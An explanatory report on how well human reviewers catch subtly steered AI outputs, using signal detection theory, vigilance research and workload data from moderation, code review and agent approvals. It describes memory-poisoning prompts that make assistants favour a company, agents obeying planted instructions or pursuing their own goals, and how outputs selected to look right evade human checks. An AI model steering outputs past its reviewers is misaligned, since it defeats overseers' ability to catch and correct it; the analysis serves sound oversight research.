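# Can human reviewers catch subtly steered AI outputs under realistic workloads?

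## What reviewers are asked to catch, and how catching is measured

Human review is a common safeguard on artificial intelligence (AI), in which a person reads what an AI system has written or proposes to do, then approves or rejects it. Companies rely on it for business documents, software, medical advice and the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using other programs. The safeguard depends on how well reviewers spot bad outputs. Some bad outputs are obvious, but others read well while favoring a result that the reader would reject if they noticed the bias. It is an open question how often reviewers notice these at their normal working pace.

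Suppose a company collects bids for a three-year maintenance contract and has an AI system summarise them for the manager who will sign. The summary reports that supplier A has the lowest first-year price, €100,000 against B's €110,000, that A's customers praise its response times, and that B once missed a delivery date. All of this is true. But the summary leaves out that A has also missed delivery dates, and that A's price rises by 15% a year while B's stays flat, which makes A more expensive over the full term (about €347,000 against €330,000). The manager relies on the summary and picks A.

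*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a business agent that compares supplier bids and reportedly automates more than 80% of the analysis. Another agent it lists writes summaries with recommended actions for executives.

The flaw in the manager's summary is an omission. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves no text to inspect. A summary can therefore pass a check of every sentence and still lack the one condition that mattered. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes the same problem in news previews, which can lead readers to wrong conclusions without making a false statement. To find the flaw, the manager would have to open the bids, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

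### Steered outputs and honest errors

The manager can't see why the summary favours A, but the cause matters a good deal. A *steered output* looks sound, but a person's instruction or the model's own training has tilted it toward a result the reviewer would reject if they saw the tilt. If someone at supplier A found a way to instruct the AI system, the summary is steered. If the model left out the price clause because it sat in an annex on page 40, the summary contains an *honest error*, a mistake that nobody and nothing selected for being hard to notice. The two summaries could be identical word for word. An obvious violation, by contrast, looks wrong on its face. Examples are a summary claiming that B never bid, when B's bid is in the folder, and an agent's request to delete the company's accounts.

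The distinction matters because steered outputs are selected to escape notice. Honest errors vary in how visible they are, and reviewers get credit for catching the glaring ones. Somebody who wants A to win will discard a version that looks suspicious and try another wording. Training that rewards a model for human approval can similarly filter out noticeable errors without anyone intending it, which blurs the line between the two categories. A reviewer's record on honest errors therefore probably overstates their chances of catching steering. However, someone who reads ten steered summaries might become suspicious because all ten favour A, whereas honest errors would tend to scatter among the bidders.

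Over 60 days of examining links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found that 31 ordinary businesses had used 50 distinct hidden prompts to try to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source or favour it later. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on the advice of an assistant with such a planted memory. The prompts' success varied by assistant and over time, so the count measures attempts, not how many answers were steered.

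Tilts also arise unintentionally. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often four language models, some of them now old, changed a text's framing when summarising it, for instance from neutral to negative. Most did so in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. For agents, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the AI company Anthropic describes its coding agent, draws a similar distinction between honest errors and steering as causes of dangerous actions. An agent may make an honest error by overstepping while trying to help, or by misjudging what an action will affect. Steering covers cases where the agent obeys instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursues a goal of its own.

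### The review jobs

The evidence comes from five kinds of work. They differ most in how much of the underlying material the reviewer has within reach.

When an agent asks permission to act, the person often sees very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four approval screens. The plainest left out the action's arguments, the relevant policy, the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences, while the fullest included all four. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a still more detailed, hypothetical screen for procurement, where a director deciding on an exclusive contract sees the proposed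 terms, the supplier evidence, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the review. Even that would not help the manager in the bid example if the agent that favours A also picked the evidence. Approvals usually have no time limit, so the user could read the script first, but doing so for every request would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

Checking code is slower. The reviewer gets a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes with a description, and can read the changes line by line, run the program and run tests. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, and a deliberate weakness would be somewhere else. The reviewer chooses how long to spend, but new work keeps arriving. At the robotics company Nuro, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), agents work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning.

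A clinician who reads a scan with AI advice is in a better position than the manager, because the raw evidence is on the screen beside the system's marks, score or written opinion. How fast the clinician must work depends on the day's list of patients. The clinician may learn whether the advice was right only from a biopsy, an operation or the patient's later health. These results come too late for the decision, but they allow researchers to go back to old cases with known outcomes.

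Content moderators, who decide whether social media posts stay up, have seconds to judge each post against a long set of platform rules. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025). *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland article about that research, gives their usual load as around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each. Other counts are lower. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites 600 to 800 items a day, which works out at 36 to 48 seconds each over eight hours. A moderator in *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reported 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. Those numbers don't fill a working day (1,000 cases at 12 seconds take three hours and twenty minutes), so either the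 shift includes a lot besides deciding cases or one of the figures is wrong. Moderators' decisions are hard to check against a correct answer, because the standard is a policy that people read differently. The annotators in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reached an agreement of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The last job is grading answers that companies use to train a model. The grader sees a question and one or more answers, and scores them or picks the best one. *Engineered precarities* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, describes data workers and moderators handling queues of tasks under targets for both volume and accuracy. A grader can check a sum quickly, but checking a long research summary against its sources could take hours.

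### Measures of catching

Take a queue of 1,000 bid summaries, 20 of which wrongly favour one bidder, and a reviewer who works through all of them:

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Good summaries | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of reviewed items that are bad, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The *detection rate* is the share of bad items that the reviewer flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good items that the reviewer flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 12 of 61, or about 20%.

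Precision falls fast as bad items become rarer. If the same 20 bad summaries were hidden among 10,000 and the reviewer were exactly as good, the 12 correct flags would come with 499 false ones, a precision of 2.3%. Whoever follows up the flags will soon stop taking them seriously. A reviewer can also raise the detection rate just by flagging more of everything, so some studies add measures such as d′ and AUROC, which separate skill from readiness to flag.

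Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Moderators work to a standard of at least 95% accuracy, according to NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, but someone who approved all 1,000 summaries in the queue above without reading them would score 98%. Approving everything would score lower in a queue with a larger share of bad items, which is likely in moderation because users or software have usually already flagged the posts. Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, which would be fine if nearly all the requests were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against taking repeated approval as trust, since it can also result from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

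A working review queue records what reviewers flagged, but a miss looks the same as a correct approval until something goes wrong. To measure a detection rate, researchers therefore need to know the right answers independently. They can plant known bad items in the queue (*test items*), go back to cases whose outcomes have since emerged, or ask experts to review the items again. Expert review is the weakest method for steered outputs because the same steering may mislead the experts.

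Two habits of human reviewers come up throughout the evidence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid in place of checking the evidence oneself, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error* the reviewer misses a problem because the aid did not flag it: a contract tool highlights risky clauses, skips one, and the lawyer skips it too. In a *commission error* the reviewer acts on wrong advice, as the manager does who signs with A while B's cheaper offer lies in the folder. Omission errors are the worry in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026): if an AI system leaves a finding out, automation bias predicts that the clinician won't recover it independently. (The term refers to the reviewer's lapse. A summary that leaves out a price clause has an omission in it, which is a different thing.)

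The *vigilance decrement* is the drop in a person's detection rate as they keep watching for rare events. A reviewer shows this decrement if they flag four of every five bad summaries in the first half hour and two of every five in the third hour, provided the bad summaries were equally hard to spot throughout.

### What makes a workload realistic

An experiment can copy one part of a reviewer's workload and get the others badly wrong. The number of items is the easiest part to state. Each of the 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* made 12 approval decisions, while Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds a day. Time per item is a separate part of the workload, since a code reviewer may have three items and a whole afternoon to review them.

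Researchers know least about how rare steered outputs are. An organisation can estimate how common honest errors are by auditing a sample, but nobody has a comparable figure for steered outputs in ordinary use. Researchers who run experiments in which a third or a half of the items are bad choose that share for convenience, because at 1 in 1,000 they would need an enormous number of judgements to observe a handful of misses.

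Reviewers also differ in how long they work and what else they have to do. The 19 American moderators in *I've Seen Enough* (2025) averaged about 38 hours a week, with 4.7 hours a day spent sorting potentially distressing images. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that some workers put in up to 20 hours a day. For developers, reviewing is only a small part of the job. Permission prompts reach them in the middle of projects, and an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four agent sessions going at once and checks on them when needed. A volunteer who has nothing to do for twenty minutes except judge summaries works under easier conditions than any of these people, especially if the experimenter has mentioned that some of the summaries may be slanted.

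### Why the detection rate matters

Human judgements are used to train the systems under review. If graders consistently prefer fluent answers with hidden flaws, this training teaches the model to produce more of them, which makes the next graders' task harder.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that as AI agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people cannot approve each one. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, along with batch review and help from AI. Anthropic made a similar change in August 2026, when an automated check replaced most approval prompts in its coding agent by default on individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and each of these human checks matters more now that there are fewer of them.

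Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Providers must supply their systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this tendency, interpret outputs correctly, and disregard or reverse them. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The article sets no required detection rate and no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee.

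None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many items each reviewer is given.

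## What theory predicts about rare and plausible errors

Doubling a reviewer's queue may make the reviewer worse at telling bad outputs from good ones, or it may just make them less willing to flag anything. These failures need different remedies, but a detection rate alone doesn't show which one has occurred. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, has a separate measure for each. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a person's monitoring of an AI system as this kind of judgement.

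### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory treats a reviewer's suspicion of each output as a single number. Some good outputs look more suspicious than others, for example because they are oddly worded, and their scores form a bell curve. The scores of bad outputs form a second bell curve, centered higher on the scale. In the simplest version, called equal-variance, the two curves are equally wide. The reviewer flags any output that scores above some cutoff. Because the curves overlap, any cutoff will miss some bad outputs and flag some good ones.

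*Sensitivity*, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, or c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those centres. A reviewer with a higher c demands more evidence before flagging. Three formulas follow:

- detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)
- AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. AUROC is the chance that a random bad output seems more suspicious than a random good one, and 0.5 means the reviewer is guessing. It doesn't depend on c, because moving the cutoff doesn't change the curves. The formulas can also be used to calculate d′ and c from a reviewer's results. The reviewer of the 1,000 bid summaries, who caught 60% of the bad ones and flagged 5% of the good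 ones, had a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7.

A reviewer's d′ depends as much on the material as on the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* points out that reviewers need cues that are accessible, observable and timely before their own ability to notice anything matters. The manager who sees only the bid summary has a d′ close to zero for the missing price clause, however sharp they are, but might have a very high one with the bids open on the desk.

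### Why a busy reviewer flags less

Suppose a reviewer checks 2,000 outputs in an eight-hour day, or one every 14.4 seconds, which is somewhat faster than the Indian content moderators with their 1,500 posts. One percent of the outputs are steered, so 20 are steered and 1,980 are good. The reviewer has a respectable d′ of 1.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86. The table shows the results for three cutoffs, assuming each flag takes five minutes to follow up.

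| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered outputs caught, of 20 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| False alarms, of 1,980 | 449 | 79 | 9 |
| Precision | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| Follow-up work | 39 hours | 7 hours | 1 hour |

At c = 0 the reviewer catches most of the steered outputs, but one day of reviewing creates a full working week of follow-up, which few organisations would accept. Raising c to 1 cuts the follow-up to about 7 hours but loses roughly half the catch. Each extra steered output caught at c = 0 rather than c = 1 therefore takes about four more hours of follow-up. A team with only one hour a day for follow-up can handle 12 flags, which pushes c up to about 1.85 and reduces the catch to 3 of 20. Precision improves as c rises, so the colleagues who handle the flags may well think the reviewer is getting better.

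The best cutoff depends on how rare bad outputs are and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing people who work with AI, gives the standard formula. In words:

β = (good outputs ÷ bad outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here, the loss from a false alarm is how much worse off the organisation is when the reviewer flags a good output than when the reviewer passes it. The loss from a miss is how much worse off it is when the reviewer passes a bad output than when the reviewer flags it. β is how many times more common a given degree of suspicion must be among bad outputs than among good ones before an output that raises it is worth flagging. In the equal-variance model, c = ln(β)/d′.

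When 1% of outputs are bad, the first factor is 99. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the best c would be about 3.1, and the reviewer should flag one output every three days. A cutoff of c = 1 is right if a miss is as bad as 22 false alarms, which take just under two hours at five minutes each. For c = 0, a miss has to be as bad as 99 false alarms, which take a little over eight hours. People who call a reviewer careless may disagree with the reviewer about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

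If bad outputs become ten times rarer, at 1 in 1,000, and nothing else changes, a reviewer who was right to choose c = 1 should now choose about 2.5. Their detection rate then falls from 40% to 4% with no loss of skill. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found this pattern in pooled experiments on visual search, where rarity shifted the criterion a lot but had no significant effect on sensitivity.

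The formula assumes that the reviewer knows how common bad outputs are. Nobody knows this for steered outputs, and a reviewer who estimates the rate from the ones they catch will guess too low. Someone who finds 8 steered outputs in 2,000 could reasonably conclude that the rate is 0.4%, raise their cutoff, find fewer the next day and lower the estimate again.

### Where the attention goes

The example holds d′ at 1.5, but a reviewer can lower their own d′ by looking less carefully. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model of visual search in which people have two thresholds: how much evidence they need before they call something a target (the criterion), and how long they search before giving up. A reviewer with 14.4 seconds per item has to give up early, so they never apply the criterion to evidence they would have found with more time.

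Reviewers also have other work competing for their attention. Checking an automated system too little is usually called *complacency*. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task would lose because an agent keeps working when the engineer looks away, but the engineer's own code doesn't get written. Skipped checks also rarely have visible consequences, so little draws the engineer's attention back to the agent.

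Researchers had mostly studied complacency separately from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, with attention central to both. On this account, a lawyer can skip a clause that the contract tool failed to highlight without being convinced that the tool is infallible, because the lawyer gave most of their attention to the highlighted text.

According to the review, both experts and beginners show complacency and automation bias. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and the bias affects teams as well as individuals. These findings make sense if people are short of attention, since telling them to be careful doesn't give them more of it. In that case, the EU AI Act's requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias would achieve little unless their workload is also reduced.

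The experiments behind this theory studied aviation, medicine and the military, well before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) identifies two differences between advice from a language model and older automated advice. The model's advice comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and it has the same voice in every field, including those where the user has no procedure for checking it. Both differences would probably make the attention problem worse, because reading the explanation takes time and feels like checking.

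### When seldom checking is reasonable

Neville Moray, who studied how operators monitor machines, objected to the idea of complacency. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). Moray also argued that if a system fails once in 10,000 cases, a person with other work who checks one case in a hundred may be dividing their attention correctly, yet will still miss nearly every failure. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argued that supposed complacency may often come from the complexity of making decisions under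 uncertainty.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where automation handled one of several tasks. They assigned a penalty to departures from that strategy and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, so Moray's objection doesn't explain the whole shortfall. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the automation was making them complacent. The best strategy in the model was also the same however reliable the automation was, though this result is specific to the simulation, and other models of checking give a different answer.

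*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking an AI's draft as a search. If the draft contains a defect, the chance that the reviewer still hasn't found it falls exponentially with time. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find a defect that is there, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with the consequences if nobody finds it. Checking is then not worthwhile if the error rate is below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the ideal checking time is five minutes multiplied by the natural logarithm of the actual error rate divided by 0.85%.

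When 10% of drafts are defective, the ideal reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each and catches 92% of the defects. When an improved model lowers the defect rate to 1%, the ideal reviewer spends 50 seconds on each draft and catches 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts go out with a defect, so the better model saves review time but doesn't reduce defects in the finished work. A researcher who measured only the detection rate would think the reviewer had stopped caring.

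In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed defects are counted, provided the true rate is well above the threshold. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so too much suspicion does less harm than too little. In a small experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts had a tenth of their real error rate. The reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment did not test whether people respond the same way.

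Under Moray's argument, someone still has to establish that the system is reliable enough to check so seldom. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident the error rate is below 0.85%, someone must fully check 352 drafts in a row without finding a defect.

How much a reviewer checks also depends on who is harmed by a missed error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a fully rational worker, with no automation bias, who chooses how much to delegate to an AI system and how hard to check the results. In the main example, success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight that the worker does. Under conditions like these, some workers are better off checking less than the institution would want, or not checking at all. A very small difference in the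 ability to verify can lead one worker to delegate everything unchecked and another to check what they delegate.

In Mackowiak and Wiederholt's economic model (*Inattention to Rare Events*, 2011), people who can process only a limited amount of information are unprepared for improbable situations, especially when the right response is unrelated to the usual one. This describes review quite well, because reviewers usually approve an output and move on, which doesn't prepare them to work out why a supplier summary always leaves out the same clause.

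Accounts from users of AI agents give some support to both theories. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, much as Moray would expect. Some deliberately paid less attention when a task didn't warrant more. But others lapsed without noticing at the time, including one who recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

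Whether reviewers miss bad outputs through laziness, overload or rational choice doesn't change how many get through, but it does change the remedy. If reviewers already check as much as is worthwhile for them, warnings will do little, and an organisation should make checking easier or increase the consequences of a miss for the reviewer. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find a defect also halves the share of drafts that go out with one, as long as checking remains worthwhile and nothing else changes.

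### Why steering should be harder to catch

All these models assume that bad outputs have not been selected to look right, which is reasonable for unintentional errors. Steered outputs have been selected this way, so they seem less suspicious on average. In signal detection terms, the distribution of suspicion for bad outputs moves closer to the distribution for good ones, and d′ itself falls.

The effect is large. Take the reviewer from the example with c = 1, who flags 4% of good outputs, and suppose they keep flagging at the same degree of suspicion while selection lowers d′:

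| d′ | AUROC | Detection rate | Caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 40% | 8 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 23% | 4 or 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 11% | 2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4% | 1 |

The value of c changes from row to row because the midpoint between the curves moves while the cutoff stays fixed. The reviewer's false alarms don't change. When d′ drops from 1.5 to 0.5, the day's flags fall from 87 to 81, a difference a supervisor would put down to chance. If steered outputs looked better than ordinary good ones, d′ would be negative and the reviewer would do worse than someone flagging at random.

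The table assumes particular values of d′, and we can't tell from theory which of them is realistic. There is some reason to think that selection could make errors harder to detect, though. Okumura cites research in which users tended to prefer answers that matched their expectations over more accurate ones, a preference that training on human feedback may pass on to models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as reviewers, offers two hypotheses about how an elaborate record of the steps behind a recommendation might affect its review. The record could make errors harder to tell from sound work, which lowers d′. Or it could invite more doubt, which lowers c and produces more false alarms on correct work, in which case appearing thorough would work against whoever was steering the output.

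Selection can only remove signs that somebody, or the training process, was in a position to select against. Even a summary that looks flawless can contradict the bids in the folder, and a manager who opens the bids can check for that. A steered output also has to change the decision to be useful to whoever steered it, so something important is usually missing or wrong. A detection rate measured on honest errors is therefore likely to be too optimistic for reviewers who judge an output by how it reads, and less so for those who check the sources.

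Steering also weakens the case for checking rarely. Lijo's reviewer faces a fixed error rate and a fixed loss per miss, but a person who steers outputs can adapt to how much reviewers check and choose the decisions where a miss does the most harm. The 352 clean drafts are weaker evidence too, because they show only that defects a full check would catch are rare.

### What a second reviewer adds

One response to a low detection rate is to have two people review everything. In the example with c = 1, each reviewer misses 60% of the steered outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same output with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Together they therefore catch 64%, or about 13 of the 20, provided one flag is enough to stop an output. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification works this way, since either person can block a match. If both reviewers had to flag an output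 to stop it, they would catch only 16%.

Adding a second reviewer also raises false alarms from 79 to about 155 and follow-up to 14 hours. A single reviewer who flags more, lowering c to about 0.39, also catches 64%, but with about 253 false alarms and 22 hours of follow-up. The pair needs 8 fewer hours of follow-up, but the second reviewer's day takes 8 hours. By these estimates, the two options take the same total time, even if the two reviewers' misses are fully independent.

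In practice, two reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss an error is 0.36 + 0.24ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the pair catches 52% of errors, compared with 64% if their misses were independent. At ρ = 1 the second reviewer adds nothing to the 40% that the first catches alone. Measured gains from second readers vary, as expected if ρ varies too.

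Adding reviewers helps less when they share a blind spot. Suppose that half of the steered outputs are biased in ways that no reviewer checks for, and that each reviewer independently misses 20% of the other half. Each reviewer then misses 60% overall, and two together miss 52%, because the second can help only with the half that reviewers can detect. Ten such reviewers would still miss about half of the steered outputs, whereas ten who each missed 60% independently would together miss fewer than 1 in 100.

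Reviewers probably share blind spots more often with steered errors than with honest ones, because an output selected to look right to one reviewer will tend to look right to a colleague who has the same training and sees the same screen. In the bid example, a second manager who reads the same summary will not see the missing clause either. The company would do better to give that manager the original bids and have them choose a supplier before they see the summary.

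## Laboratory studies of sustained watching and automated aids

People who watch for something rare can start to miss more of it within half an hour. During the Second World War, trained radar operators on British patrol aircraft missed more German submarines the longer their watches went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His experiments, published in 1948, started a long line of research on sustained watching. Psychologists later ran similar experiments on people supervising machines and people searching for objects that seldom appear. None of the participants reviewed steered text, but they faced much the same conditions as a reviewer with 2,000 outputs to check.

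### The clock test

Mackworth reproduced the monotony of watching a radar screen with a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step a second. Participants had to report the occasional double step. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that participants detected about 10 percent fewer double steps after the first half hour. Detection then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. With a drop the size of the first one, a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 bad summaries would catch only 10 or 11. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If reviewers' detection declines in the same way,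 a content moderator spends nearly all of an eight-hour shift at the lower detection rate.

A half-hour break restored performance fully. In another condition, participants also waited for a telephone message. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. But the encouragement may not have caused the improvement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, treat the call as an interruption and note that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Mackworth also told some participants to expect more signals whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, and this didn't help either.

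The decline doesn't appear in every task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance fell from the first signal. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall with time. They also discuss the objection that the decrement is a product of the laboratory, where people are given a pointless task and have no stake in the result. They answer that researchers have found similar declines in automated driving and military surveillance, where misses have consequences. Even so, a decline measured in people watching a clock hand is poor grounds for predicting how much a code reviewer's performance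 will fall over a workday.

### Sensitivity or criterion

The decline could come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion. Two teams applied signal detection theory to this question in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity.

Raja Parasuraman suggested in 1979 that whether sensitivity falls over time depends on the task. He had people listen for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, or for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they could recognize only by remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Participants reported fewer signals as time passed in all four combinations of task and rate, but their sensitivity fell only when they had to compare loudness from memory at the faster rate.

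See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that losses of sensitivity were much more widespread. Their measure was the drop in sensitivity from the first to the last period of a watch, divided by the unexplained variation in the scores. The average was 0.71. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the breakdown by type of task, with the number of conditions in brackets:

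| | Letters, digits and other symbols | Brightness, loudness and other physical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison in view, slow | 0.00 (1) | 0.91 (7) |
| Comparison in view, fast | 0.47 (30) | 0.74 (30) |
| Comparison from memory, slow | 0.78 (3) | 0.38 (15) |
| Comparison from memory, fast | 0.76 (5) | 0.72 (45) |

Text review most resembles the slow tasks with symbols, though even Parasuraman's slow rate of one sound every four seconds was several times faster than a moderator gets through posts. The first column is weak evidence that reviewers hold up well with the source beside the output and get worse when they work from memory, because its two slow entries rest on only four conditions in total and the symbols were things like blurred digits.

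The average of 0.71 is also in dispute. Thomson and colleagues argued that many recent experiments can't measure sensitivity properly because participants raise almost no false alarms. For example, a watcher with a true d′ of 3 who raises their criterion from 1.2 to 1.8 will catch 62% of targets at first and 38% later. In 100 harmless items, they will most likely raise no false alarms in either period, so the measured false alarm rate will be zero both times. A researcher who applies the standard correction, counting zero as half an error, will calculate that d′ fell from about 2.9 to 2.3, even though the true value stayed at 3.

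To test this, Thomson and colleagues showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw names of animals without four legs, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers analyzed only these two kinds of animal names, the criterion became stricter over time and sensitivity did not fall. This task is closer to reading than watching a clock hand is, but still very different from judging an argument. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older literature. A later method, which compares responses to signals of different strengths, has given mixed results. One study found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. A reanalysis of a larger dataset found lapses instead of the sensitivity loss. Klein and Feltmate conclude that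 some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that rejecting all of them would go too far.

The stricter criterion is much less controversial. A plausible explanation is that people start a watch expecting more targets than there are, then report targets less often as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. If it is right, part of what looks like fatigue is a reasonable response to how rare targets are, and a well-rested reviewer would show it too.

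### Boredom or exhausted attention

Researchers also disagree about why attention lapses. Some attribute it to overload, because watching is demanding and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can replenish it. Others attribute it to underload, because watching is so dull that the mind wanders. An organization that accepted the overload explanation would give its reviewers less to do, while one that accepted the underload explanation might give them more interesting work.

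In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tried to separate the two with 266 students. A small oval flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and the students pressed a key if it was 25 millimeters from the center and ignored it if it was 20. After nearly two minutes, one group rested while a countdown showed the time left, another switched to spotting a letter O among Ds and backward Ds, and a third continued with the ovals. This phase lasted 1.76 minutes, and then all three groups did the oval task.

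Helton and Russell measured sensitivity on the A′ scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in students who had rested, but fell from 0.910 to 0.886 in those who had switched tasks and from 0.908 to 0.883 in those who had carried on. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after switching and 70 after continuous work. Switching tasks did not improve accuracy, as it should have if the students had merely been bored with the ovals. In a second experiment, 521 students also performed best after rest and worst after continuous work.

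These results favor overload, but not decisively. The first experiment took less than five minutes, and 18% of the ovals were targets, so the students were not keeping a long watch for a rare event. Searching for an O among Ds also does little to relieve boredom. The use of A′ is another problem, because simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe show that it can fall when only the criterion has changed.

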